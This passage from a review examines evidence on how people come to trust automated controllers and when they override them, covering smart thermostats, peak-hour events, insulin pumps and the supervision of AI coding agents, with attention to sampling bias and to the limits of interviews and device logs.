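An occupant could also notice that she is cold and draw the wrong conclusion. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots without one, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. Similarly, an occupant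 who feels cold while the thermostat reads 21 °C might decide that she is tired or getting sick. If she then spent an hour under a blanket, it would be wrong to count that hour as patience with the controller, because she would not know that the heating had failed.

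## Interviews with people living with automated heating and insulin delivery

Interviews are the simplest way to find out why people behave as they do. An occupant who spends an hour under a blanket, for example, may be waiting for the heating to recover, or she may think she is getting ill. Interviews can also cover months of use, while laboratory sessions last two or three hours, and the people interviewed depend on their controllers for warmth or for their health. However, researchers have to rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

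### A heating system that learned in three homes

For *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system* (2017), Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson installed an experimental system in three British homes for five to six months between February and July 2015. Each room had an electric heater on a remotely controlled plug, a thermometer and a motion sensor. The system used the motion data to predict when people would be in each room. It then drew up a schedule for each room and day of the week, and switched the heaters on early enough to warm the rooms in time. The occupants could see and change the temperatures in a phone app. The researchers explained little about the automation, and told the occupants only in the last interview that a computer had also been making decisions.

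Carl, a student who lived alone (the names are pseudonyms), wanted the building to adjust to whatever he was wearing. Paul and Diane mainly wanted to save money. John and Mildred's flat rarely needed heating because warmth came through from the neighbours.

The app recorded each time someone looked at a room and each time they changed its temperature. In the first months, people looked at rooms many times for every change they made. Later the two counts were about the same, so people were mostly opening the app to change something. This could be a sign of growing trust, since people in the driving and spacecraft experiments also tended to check less when they had no reason for doubt. But Mildred said she kept looking at first because it was fun to see the temperature, and then stopped, which sounds more like the novelty wearing off.

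The weather was also getting warmer. The researchers asked Carl whether that was why he changed the temperature less often, but they did not adjust their counts for it. Warmer weather better explains why people used the app less overall than why they checked it fewer times per temperature change, although people also have little reason to check five rooms in June.

The occupants could also rate how much control they felt over the heating, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The average was 4.3, and ratings were slightly higher while the system was following its own schedule than at other times. However, the app asked for a rating after every temperature change, and nearly all of the roughly 400 ratings came then, so they mostly describe how people felt when they had just taken control. This makes them weak evidence that people can keep their sense of control under automation.

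The ratings are also a poor guide to trust. John and Mildred gave the lowest, averaging 2.3, although they had the least to complain about. Mildred explained that they hardly used the heaters, so she didn't feel she was controlling anything. Carl gave low ratings at first because the system was slow and, he said, "I was getting angry at it". He later realised he was still giving low scores "because I had been giving it low scores", even though the heating was mostly fine by then. Similarly, students in the Berlin experiments kept checking carefully after their trust had recovered.

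Diane came closest to describing what waiting was like. At first she felt very much in control if a heater came on at once, and not at all if it took a few minutes. Paul remembered her asking whether the heater was on three minutes after she had switched it on. Diane said this settled down over time, perhaps because she had learned how long the system took to respond.

Paul thought he would need a year or two with the system before he trusted it enough to switch the heating on remotely on his way home in winter. Meanwhile, he turned on the bedroom heater only when he was in the room, partly because he worried it might start a fire while he was out. His lack of trust therefore led him to put up with more cold. Someone who saw only his room temperatures and app use might have mistaken this for patience and great trust in his heating.

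### Changing the temperature before it is uncomfortable

All the occupants told the researchers that they used the app because they were uncomfortable. The records only partly support this. Kruusimagi and colleagues matched 174 changes to the temperature setting with ratings of how warm people felt. About 70% of the changes came at room temperatures where the person would most likely feel between slightly cool and slightly warm. Rooms were also no colder or hotter than usual when people changed the setting. People most often rated themselves "slightly warm" or "cool" at those moments, so some changes did follow discomfort.

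Kruusimagi and colleagues conclude that people often adjusted the system in advance, for example by turning the heating down as soon as they felt it getting warm, before it could overshoot. One interviewee, Diane, would raise the bedroom temperature by a few degrees and lower it again once the heaters got going. An override like hers could even come from someone who understands the system well and knows that the room will keep warming after the heater switches off, so it doesn't show that the person has lost patience.

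### Early Nest owners

The Nest was the first mass-market thermostat in America to learn a schedule from its users' adjustments. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought the first version, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. In 18 of the 19 homes, a man was in charge of the thermostat, and most participants were technically skilled.

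One owner wrote in his diary that the thermostat's minimal instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". He could not tell whether it had finished learning. He disliked the schedule it had produced after three days and decided it would be easier to set one by hand. Lee and See say that a description of what a system is for can support trust at first, but the description he had wasn't enough to make him wait for a better schedule.

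Another owner was working at home in Arizona one afternoon when he noticed that it was getting warmer and did not know why. The room had reached about 80 °F (27 °C) because the thermostat had switched to its setting for an empty house. He set it back to 73 °F and turned the feature off. Although the feature was now off, he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure that it registered him. A week later he regretted turning the feature off, because the air conditioning had been cooling his empty home all day. He still left it off because he expected it to fail again. This meant he could never see it work, and the occupant who always turns the dial up has the same problem.

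A third owner had the opposite problem. Two months after installing her thermostat, she discovered that it had failed for several days to detect that nobody was home and had kept cooling the house during the hottest week. People usually notice a cold living room within minutes, even if they never look at the thermostat, but because the house was empty, the waste continued until she checked.

One man stopped trusting his thermostat although it hadn't broken down. He was satisfied with it in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter when she visited, and the thermostat had treated this as a new routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. The thermostat had accurately learned which temperatures he asked for, but it had no information about why he asked for them.

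Once most households had settled on a schedule, they paid less attention to it and to the thermostat's record of energy use. Warmer weather is a less likely explanation here than in the British homes, because Yang and Newman's households joined at different times of the year and several were cooling their homes. But the owners' excitement about a new gadget had also faded, which may explain some of the change.

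### Being cold for a reason

One Nest owner raised his cooling setpoint by a degree after seeing the air conditioner run for at least ten hours a day. He didn't mind being less comfortable, because it was his "conscious decision". Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, studied this kind of choice in 30 British households over four weeks in February and March 2015. They gave each household a thermostat that could lower the temperature when energy became expensive. The price changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, following real British market prices from the year before. Each household paid for its heating out of £100 it was given at the start and kept whatever was left.

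Ten of the 30 households set how the temperature should respond to the price. The other 20 had thermostats that learned this from their adjustments. At the end, the researchers interviewed 26 of the households, and everyone they spoke to was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices for them. One man added that it had to be very easy to override.

Most people found out how much cold they would accept by trial and error. One woman thought that the heating had failed: "It was freezing cold and it must've broken." Her thermostat was one of the manual ones, so it was following settings she had chosen. She had agreed to be colder when energy was expensive, but only discovered what this felt like when it happened. When she saw on the screen that the price was 35p, she understood why it was cold and which setting to change, and she raised the temperature for expensive periods rather than put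 up with it.

Money probably explains much of people's patience in this trial. Average spending was between £30 and £55 depending on the type of thermostat, so people kept about half or more of the £100, and several said that they wore a jumper or used a blanket when prices were high. Two households kept the same temperature at every price, so even payment did not persuade everyone. Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of thermostat in how people used them or how much they saved, but with ten households of each type and very different habits, they could have detected only large differences.

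According to the waiting rule, people should wait less when overriding is easy. People in this trial said easy overriding made them happier to have the automation. Both can be true, because an occupant who knows she can step in at any time may be more willing to leave an automatic thermostat running all winter, and also quicker to step in on a particular cold morning.

### A radiator that switched itself off

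In *Catch My Drift?* (2014), Clear, Friday and colleagues tried to get eight university students used to cooler rooms. For about 50 days in winter, they replaced the students' radiator controls with a program that lowered its target temperature by 0.2 °C a day, towards a minimum of 16 °C. A student who felt cold could press a "Make it warmer" button on a web page, which raised the target by 3 °C for 90 minutes. The page didn't show the room temperature, and the researchers didn't tell the students that the aim was to change their habits.

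The rooms cooled by less than 2 °C on average because of insulation, heat from the neighbours and the students' use of the button. The falling target soon stopped making any difference, so the students mostly described living with a radiator that often switched itself off.

Two students, Kate and Chloe, took easily to the automated heating. They wore an extra layer, and Chloe pressed the button about once every two days. Both said they could tolerate some discomfort as long as the room was heating up. This is the clearest statement in the heating interviews that people will tolerate a temporary bad result because they expect it to improve.

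But Kate and Chloe also had other reasons for waiting. Chloe had perceived control, saying "I know the option is there". Both often found it too much bother to open a laptop to press the button. Chloe had also discovered that an unheated room was less unpleasant than she had feared, so in the waiting rule each minute of discomfort counts for less. She also noticed that when the 90 minutes ended, the room felt colder than if she hadn't pressed the button. This fits Jung and Jazizadeh's finding that people wanted a warmer room after being in a warm one.

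Three others, Luke, Stephanie and James, tried to keep their radiators on as much as possible and remained frustrated until the end. James and Luke pressed the button before they were cold, whenever they noticed that the radiator was off, sometimes because they had heard the valve close. James and Stephanie each pressed it more than five times a day on average. More trust in the controller's competence probably wouldn't have helped these students, because it was working as the researchers intended. They had built it to provide less heat, and the students wanted warm rooms and light clothes.

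### Explanations to discourage fiddling

John, from the third home in Kruusimagi and colleagues' trial, thought that if he had known how the system worked, he might have trusted it instead of trying to turn it off. This fits Lee and See's view that people can base trust on how automation works as well as on its record. Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, tried to build this kind of trust by explaining a heating system to its users. The system combined an electric heat pump, which warms a home slowly, with a gas boiler. It might start heating well in advance, or delay heating when demand for electricity was high, and users could disrupt its plan by changing the settings.

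The researchers first took 14 people through five imagined situations, using a paper version of the controls. Participants said they would step in when they were uncomfortable or the system did something unexpected, but that a suitable explanation could dissuade them. The researchers then wrote short messages for the seven kinds of decision that users might question. During preheating, for example, the message gave the time it would take to reach 19 °C and listed what the estimate depended on, such as the outdoor temperature and how well the home holds heat. Users could ask for a graph with more detail.

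In an experiment, 60 people saw five simulated heating situations, explained with text, a graph, both or neither. People who got explanations, especially written ones, described the system's behaviour more accurately, but they didn't feel they understood it better, and they didn't trust it more. Across all 60 people, those who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but that could be because people who already trust a system are less likely to worry about what they don't understand.

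The explanations did change what people based their trust on. People without one paid more attention to whether the system was predictable, while people with one considered what it was doing and whether they agreed. Explanations could therefore make people less tolerant of a cold room in a peak-hour programme. An occupant who can't tell why her room is cold may assume the heating is slow that evening, but if she reads that the electricity company has delayed it, she may object to the delay.

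Nobody in this experiment was cold, and the researchers did not measure how much people fiddled with the controls. They planned to test the messages in real homes in the winter of 2017–18. The way such messages are delivered would also matter. Kruusimagi and colleagues' system sent 3,059 notifications to its three households, which opened 1.8% of them, so an explanation would probably do more good on the screen where people change the temperature.

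### How a closed-loop insulin pump works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it through a small tube under the skin. Most current systems are hybrids because users still have to enter the carbohydrate in their meals, and the pump then gives a larger dose, called a bolus.

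Glucose falls slowly after a correction because the insulin has to pass from under the skin into the blood before it can act. Rapid-acting insulin typically works hardest one to two hours after the pump delivers it and keeps working for several hours. The program also has to be cautious because it can stop giving insulin but can't take back what it has already given.

Suppose a woman's glucose is 13 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), her pump is aiming for 7, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 3 mmol/L over four hours. Two units are enough, but even if the insulin worked at a steady rate, her glucose would still be above 12 after half an hour. If she decided the pump was failing and gave herself two more units, her glucose would fall towards a dangerously low 1 mmol/L unless the pump withheld enough of its usual background insulin.

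A needless override is therefore much worse for an insulin user than for an occupant who fetches a fan heater. This makes $M$, the loss from overriding, larger in the waiting rule, so waiting is worthwhile at a lower level of trust. But high glucose also does more harm than a cool room, which raises the level of trust needed.

### The probation period

Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed 24 people (15 adults and teenagers with diabetes, and nine parents) before they started using a closed-loop system and again three months later. At the first interview, participants expected to check glucose levels often in the early weeks and to disconnect or override the system if they had doubts. One parent did not intend to let their son out of sight.

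At the second interview, participants described a probation period that typically lasted several weeks. One adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week, and less often after that. People came to trust the system because they saw it make sensible decisions and respond faster than they could. One said it was doing "a better job than I could do myself".

Users in other studies went through a similar early phase, which could pass quickly. Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023), in *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, spoke to ten participants in a New Zealand trial of an open-source system that people with diabetes first developed for themselves. One adult was anxious and obsessed with checking the phone for the first 24 to 48 hours, then realised the system was doing better than they had. Kruger, Deacon and colleagues (2024), in *Adjustment experiences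 of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes*, interviewed five South African teenagers, all of whom struggled to trust the technology at first. One kept pricking her finger to check her glucose.

*Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems* (Hagan, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the latest of these accounts and draws on a National Health Service (NHS) pilot in England, in which people used commercial systems in ordinary care. It includes interviews with 14 users, after at least six months of use, and 12 partners of people in the pilot. The users also distrusted the system at first, and failed sensors and blocked or misplaced tubes confirmed some of their fears. They became more confident when they saw improvements in their glucose graphs and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. One partner said that the couple had kept thinking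 they needed to intervene, but when they left the system alone, they were amazed at how quickly it brought her glucose back under control.

Frequent feedback may explain why people could settle within weeks. Suppose the pump corrects three high readings a day and never fails. Under the beta formula, a user who starts from even odds would reach a belief of 0.96 in a week, while an occupant who sees one successful warm-up each evening would reach 0.89. The pump user can also follow each correction on a graph, while the occupant has to judge by whether she still feels cold.

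How well people managed without the pump matters too. In a review, *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nefs (2022) reports that people whose glucose had been poorly controlled found it fairly easy to adapt, while people with better control and higher standards found it especially hard to give control to the program. Similarly, whether John Lee's plant operators used the automatic controllers depended on confidence in their own skill as well as on trust. The NHS pilot accepted only people with a high HbA1c, so their accounts may make the change sound easier than it would be for someone who already manages well.

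### Overrides that got in the way

Several of the people Lawton and colleagues interviewed later decided that their early overrides had been counterproductive. One adult had given extra insulin whenever the system seemed too slow, then realised that this made it harder for the program to work out how much insulin they needed. A parent who was frightened of low glucose had kept interfering, and said that things became a lot better once they stopped.

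The children's insulin system based its doses partly on the previous few days, so it lagged behind when a child's routine changed in the school holidays. One parent had not understood why their son's glucose kept going low, and tried to correct it. Once parents learned about this lag, they stopped treating an unusual day as a sign of a fault. Lee and See's second basis for trust, knowledge of the process, should be most useful in cases like this, where recent performance is poor for a good reason.

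Nefs writes that users need to avoid micromanaging and sometimes let the program deal with rising or falling glucose "at a slower and more dosed pace". Some people instead get more insulin from the pump by entering carbohydrates they haven't eaten, which gives the program false information about their meals.

It is harder to tell how much harm the early overrides did. The improvement people noticed when they stopped overriding could also have come from the program having more days of data, from clinic staff's advice about settings, or from their own growing experience. None of these studies compared users asked to leave the system alone with users asked to intervene. It is still plausible that the overrides did harm, since a program that learns from someone's recent needs will learn less accurately if that person keeps making unrecorded corrections or reporting food they didn't eat.

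Trust did not generally lead people to leave everything to the pump. Most of Lawton and colleagues' participants had expected to, but only a minority did. The others stepped in when they had information that the program lacked. An adult who had forgotten to enter a cream cake would take the dose that the pump's calculator suggested, confident that the program would allow for the extra insulin. This person trusts the controller but overrides it to get a faster correction, so counting every manual dose as a sign of distrust would misclassify them.

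Another adult described something very close to tolerance in the strict sense. When this person noticed their glucose starting to fall, they could put off eating for 30 or 60 minutes longer than before, because they expected the system to correct the drop. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes an effect that laboratory experiments have not yet tested.

### Doubts about meals and exercise

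Nefs reports that even experienced users have the least confidence in how these systems handle meals and exercise. The doubt is reasonable. A meal can raise glucose faster than insulin can lower it, and one of Lawton and colleagues' participants complained that the system couldn't cope with the speed of the rise. Exercise can lower glucose while insulin delivered an hour earlier is still working. In both cases the user knows the change is coming before the sensor can detect it.

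People who doubt the pump at the gym but trust it overnight may therefore be trusting it about as much as it deserves in each situation, and their lasting doubt needn't mean that the trial period failed. Lawton and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to tell the system more, such as how intense a workout would be or that they were having a lazy day. A household with a learning thermostat has a similar need when a guest comes to stay.

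Some of the same users may also trust the system too much at meals. Lawton and colleagues' participants, particularly teenagers and their parents, valued that it made up for forgotten doses and miscounted carbohydrates. Nefs cites reports of people forgetting key tasks, losing skill at counting carbohydrates and snacking more because they relied on the pump. Someone who forgets a dose may not know that her glucose is high, so she isn't tolerating it.

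### How the two settings differ

In both settings, people watched closely at first and less closely later, but probably for different reasons. Early app users were often curious about their heating, and could lose interest without coming to trust it. Insulin users watched because they were afraid, and stopped when they saw results. Their systems also had alarms for low or rapidly falling glucose, which helped them notice dangerous problems sooner even when they looked less often. The Nest owner whose air conditioner cooled an empty house had no such alarm.

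Insulin users could also judge the pump against their own past performance. Users and clinicians agree on time in the target range and HbA1c as measures, and most users wanted roughly what the program was designed to achieve. Many of Yang and Newman's participants, by contrast, couldn't tell whether the Nest thermostat had saved energy. Members of a household may also disagree about what a good result is. When Paul told Diane that the room was fine and she should put on a jumper, she sometimes used the temperature in the app to prove her point. If she then turned the heating up, her reason had little to do with the controller.

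People also got different levels of support. Each user in the trial that Lawton and colleagues studied got two to three hours of training, regular contact with staff and a 24-hour helpline. The occupants in Kruusimagi and colleagues' study had to work out what their heating was doing from clicking plugs and warm rooms. This may explain some of the difference in trust between heating and insulin users, and a thermostat company that offered as much support as a pump clinic might see a clearer probation period.

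### Who the interviews leave out

| | People interviewed | Time with the controller | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruusimagi and colleagues | 5, in 3 homes | 5 to 6 months | People with no interest in smart heating |
| Yang and Newman | 23, in 19 homes | Mostly 1 to 9 months | People who didn't choose to buy a Nest |
| Clear and colleagues | 8 students | About 50 days | People who pay heating bills |
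| Alan and colleagues | 26 households | 4 weeks | Those who ignored about 3,000 invitations |
| Lawton and colleagues | 15 users, 9 parents | 3 months | People who don't join clinical trials |
| Burnside and colleagues | 10 users, 5 relatives | Mostly 24 weeks | Four people who didn't reply |
| Kruger and colleagues | 5 teenagers | At least 3 months | Teenagers with poorly controlled glucose |
| Hagan and colleagues | 14 users, 12 partners | 6 to 15.5 months | People who stopped using the system |

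Samples this small can show that a reason exists, such as Paul's fear of fire, but not how common it is, and they can miss fairly common reasons. Hagan and colleagues report that 8.8% of the people in the NHS pilot stopped using the system, some because they didn't trust it or were anxious about it. A representative sample of 14 would include about one person who had stopped, but theirs included none because they interviewed only people who had continued. Nefs cites higher rates elsewhere, with up to a third of people using an early system giving up its automatic mode within six months.

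People who stayed also know the outcome, which may affect how they remember their early decisions. Hagan and colleagues interviewed each person once, after at least six months. A user who intervened in the first week and later saw good results will probably remember the override as needless panic. A user whose pump later worked badly might remember the same decision as good judgement, but she is less likely to be in the sample. Lawton and colleagues partly avoided this problem by interviewing people beforehand, although accounts of the weeks in between still depended on memory. The Arizona man's diary is better evidence on this point, because he wrote that he didn't know why his room was getting warm before he could know the outcome.

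People may also leave things out of interviews. Nefs notes that many are reluctant to tell clinicians or other people with diabetes that they trick their pumps into giving extra insulin. Lawton and colleagues tried to encourage frankness by using an interviewer from outside the clinical team and promising confidentiality. Even so, the pump's log is better evidence of snacks that users made up than their own accounts are, as long as someone can tell from the log that nobody ate them.

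## Records of when people override or step in

Device records don't depend on people's memory or candour, as interviews do, because a thermostat logs each change of setting when it happens. They can also cover thousands of homes for years. But they contain little about the person, such as whether she had noticed the cold or why she changed the setting.

### How soon people change the setting

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed records from 27,764 smart thermostats whose owners shared their data with researchers. They focused on the 1,410 homes whose owners said they lived alone, to avoid mixing changes made by different people.

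When people at home changed the setting by 2 °F (about 1 °C), half of the changes came within about 30 minutes of the previous change of setting. For changes of 8 °F (about 4.4 °C), half came within about 15 minutes. These times were nearly the same across all the homes. Kane and Sharma use the size of the change as a measure of discomfort, and conclude that people act sooner when they are more uncomfortable.

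That works only if people choose the temperature they want. Some turn the dial past it because they believe a higher setting heats a room faster, a mistake that Kempton described in 1986 as the "valve theory". The belief would be correct for a steam valve on an old radiator, which gives more heat the further you open it. According to earlier research that Kane and Sharma cite, about 30% of people make this mistake.

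The occupant of the cold living room sets the thermostat to 21 °C and then turns it up to 25 °C. Her log would show this as 4 °C of discomfort, although she only wanted 21 °C. The room passes 23 °C about 65 minutes after the heating comes on, and she might then turn the dial back down. If she does, she will have changed her own settings twice in a row even though the thermostat worked correctly.

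More than half of the manual changes in the records replaced the user's own earlier setting rather than one the automation had chosen. Kane and Sharma suspect that the valve theory explains many of them. About 20% of users tended to make several more changes after the first, a share the researchers consider close to the earlier 30%. But people may also make several changes because they are still finding out what feels comfortable, and the log looks the same either way.

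The 30 minutes also include time when the room was still warm. If a thermostat lowers its setting by 2 °F on a 9 °C day, the living room takes about 9 minutes to cool by that much. A home that loses heat ten times more slowly would take almost an hour and a half, so its owner could seem very patient just because her house is well insulated. Kane and Sharma also had to estimate when people were at home, because the motion sensors detect an occupant only about a third of the time. They ignored gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections, and the times came out longer if they allowed longer gaps.

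### The people who never override

A more serious problem is that these times come only from people who overrode. Suppose a thermostat lets five living rooms cool for an hour. Three occupants override after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the other two don't override at all. The average override time is 20 minutes, but this leaves out the two people who waited longest.

Statisticians deal with this by counting the time that everyone was exposed to the cold, including those who had not overridden when the hour ended. If the chance of an override is the same in every minute, the average waiting time is the total exposure divided by the number of overrides:

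$$\frac{10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 60}{3} = 60 \text{ minutes}.$$

This is three times the first answer. It depends on the override rate being constant, which may be wrong here, since all three overrides came in the first half-hour and none in the second. Some people may be impatient while others will wait as long as it takes. A summary that doesn't depend on a constant rate is that three of the five people had overridden by 30 minutes and two were still waiting at 60.

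If the two who stayed were asleep or out, they weren't tolerating anything, and 20 minutes would be the right average after all.

Kane and Sharma left out even more of the patient people by including only homes with at least ten manual changes, and only changes made within two hours of the previous one. A two-hour cut-off can hide large differences in patience. If people override at a constant rate and take three hours on average, the overrides made within two hours will come after 53 minutes on average. If people take ten hours on average, those overrides will come after 58 minutes.

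Kane and Sharma conclude that half of occupants will correct a 2 °F discomfort in under half an hour, but their data support this only for the discomforts that people did correct. Override records are also a poor test of whether trust makes people wait, because if it does, the people who trust their thermostats most are the least likely to appear in the data.

### Peak-hour events

Records of peak-hour events avoid part of this problem, since the electricity company knows how many thermostats it adjusted as well as how many people overrode the change. The figure of up to 30% of households overriding comes from an eight-hour event in a pilot that the utility National Grid ran in Worcester, Massachusetts. Kane and Sharma note that only 10% overrode or opted out of a three-hour event.

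These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that half of occupants act within 30 minutes. If people override at a constant rate and 10% do so in three hours, the average time to an override is about 28 hours of peak-hour events. At the same rate, about 25% would override in eight hours, not far below the 30% maximum. The 28 hours overstates tolerance, because some people were presumably out and others didn't notice. In a survey for Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, 35% said they had barely noticed a difference during an event. The market-research firm produced the paper with a company that sells services for such programmes.

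People can also reject one event and still accept the programme. National Grid (2017) reports that 98% of customers were still in the pilot after two years and close to 70% were satisfied with it. Inertia may partly explain why so many stayed, because customers had to act to leave.

Newer figures are similar. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues) cites work by Sarran and colleagues (2021) that found an opt-out rate of 14.8% in California over the 2019 season. In a February 2026 Business Wire release, the thermostat maker ecobee reported average participation of 73% across 11 events, with more than 143,000 thermostats enrolled. The other 27% can't all be counted as overrides, because a thermostat can also miss an event by being offline or switched off.

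Bourg and colleagues warn that utilities routinely remove people who opt out often. This makes the remaining customers look more tolerant than the whole group that signed up. Kane and Sharma's method, by contrast, makes people look less tolerant than they are.

The researchers also ran their own tests, covering 54 events in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. Even their count of opt-outs includes cases where another smart-home system, rather than a person, changed the setting. Participants who opted out tended to choose a temperature about a degree cooler than their original one. They may have wanted to make up for the heat, or believed that a lower setting would cool the room faster.

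Two summer tests alternated between cooling homes in advance and not doing so. Slightly more people opted out on the days with advance cooling, although utilities often claim that it makes people more comfortable and less likely to opt out. The sample was small. The result would fit Jung and Jazizadeh's finding that people preferred lower temperatures while a room was warming up than while it was cooling down, because a home that has just been cooled has further to warm.

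### Reasons behind the changes

An override is not necessarily a response to discomfort, even when a study also counts the hours when people could have overridden the thermostat but didn't. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, modelled the chance of an override in each hour when people were probably at home. Overrides were rare, at about one every two days. The researchers kept only the 119 of 701 homes where people were noticeably more likely to turn up the heating when it was colder.

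Of the 119 households, 64 were classed as "Average" and 55 as "Tolerant". By the study's formulas, if the room is at 19 °C in the morning or evening, someone in an Average household has about a 15% chance of turning up the heating in the next hour, compared with about 3% in a Tolerant household. But the Tolerant households also turned the heating down at an average of 20.4 °C, while the Average ones turned it up at 21.0 °C. Tolerant households therefore seem to prefer cooler rooms, or want to save energy, rather than put up with discomfort for longer. The formulas also don't include how long the room has been cold, so they can't describe someone who waits 20 minutes for it to warm up and then loses patience.

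Pathak and colleagues got more direct evidence of people's reasons from phone surveys. Participants answered 528 surveys, some after changing the thermostat and others at random times. Of the 220 motives they gave, 118 were reactions to feeling too hot or cold, 19 concerned another person and 18 were routine. Participants were volunteers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

The surveys also covered things that a thermostat can't record. People mentioned using a portable heater only in surveys sent at random times, never in those that followed a thermostat change. The numbers were small, but they suggest that people either use a heater or adjust the thermostat. If so, someone who always uses a heater would appear in the thermostat's log to tolerate the cold. The researchers planned a second phase in which they would simulate peak-hour events in the same homes and survey people as they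 reacted.

Some overrides are part of the user's plan. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat. The researchers gave free thermostats to a randomly chosen group of them and tracked energy use for 18 months. Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas, but the thermostats produced no clear savings. Logs from the homes with thermostats show that people scheduled about 3.7 settings a day and overrode them about 1.7 times, mostly towards more heating in winter and more cooling in summer. A few households scheduled about 55 °F (13 °C) for the day and overrode it every afternoon or evening at varying times, probably when they got home.

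Brandon and colleagues plausibly blame users' behaviour for the missing savings, but the evidence about overrides is mixed. Households that scheduled more settings than the median used about 10% less gas, while households that overrode more often did not differ consistently from those that overrode less. The researchers had no logs from homes with ordinary thermostats, so they could not test the waiting rule's prediction that people override more when they can do so from a phone.

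Leaving the settings alone is just as ambiguous. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied nine years of data from 1,263 Californian thermostats and found that 63% of households used only the factory schedules and kept much the same temperatures throughout. Their settings didn't noticeably change even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. The researchers think these households set up the thermostat once and never returned to it. Some of them may trust it completely, but others may have forgotten they can change the schedule.

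### Counting corrections to an insulin pump

An insulin pump's log could be more informative than a thermostat's because it can include glucose readings as well as doses. A researcher can then see when glucose left the target range and how far outside it was when the user stepped in. If the log also includes alarms, a user who silences a high-glucose alarm and gives no extra insulin for an hour has probably noticed the problem and decided to wait.

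Counting corrections per day could still mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's glucose is high for eight hours a day in her first month, and she gives herself four extra doses a day. Six months later it is high for four hours a day, and she gives herself two. This looks like growing trust, but she still makes one correction for every two hours of high glucose. She makes fewer corrections because her glucose control has improved, not because she has become more patient. The researcher would need to divide corrections by the time spent high, similar to dividing exposure by overrides in the example of the five living rooms.

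Some corrections would appear in the log as meals that nobody ate. A fair comparison over time would also have to separate corrections for forgotten snacks from extra doses that users give because they think the pump is too slow.

### Supervising AI coding agents

People who work with AI coding agents also have to decide when to step in. These programs, built on language models, edit files and run commands to complete software tasks. An agent's code may fail several times before it works, and the user can let the agent continue or interrupt it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval.

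Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

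Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the records show only when people stepped in, and they may have missed many other problems. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default they dislike.

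These data also have the missing-cases problem. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent, distrusted it and stopped don't appear among the experienced users.

The number of interruptions per turn also depends on how much the agent does in a turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task well, not a long-standing user. But if experienced users' turns also contain more than twice as many actions, these users could interrupt slightly less often per action even though they interrupt more often per turn.

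Interruptions also don't include rejected approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject about 3% of these requests. If a new user sees three requests in a turn and has a 3% chance of rejecting each, she will reject at least one in about 9% of turns, in addition to the 5% in which she interrupts. New users may therefore step in at least as often as experienced ones.

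Experienced users seem to watch differently, but these records can't show whether they watch less. Dropping the approval requests might not reduce attention much, because people don't seem to read them carefully. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the commands they were asked to approve with a clearly dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with little to lose, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check. People take other decisions more seriously, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

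That automatic check became the default on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Later records of how many people let the agent work without approval will therefore be weak evidence of trust, as factory schedules on a thermostat are, because people may just have kept the default.

Counting interruptions also misses most of the supervision. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, users asked for corrections or otherwise pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually once the agent had finished. The rate was similar when people let the agent write all the code. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only the second group looks like impatience.

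People's knowledge of the task also affects whether they persist. When sessions hit trouble, such as errors or failed tests, Anthropic found that novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The others may have trusted the agent more, but they were also better able to tell it what to fix.

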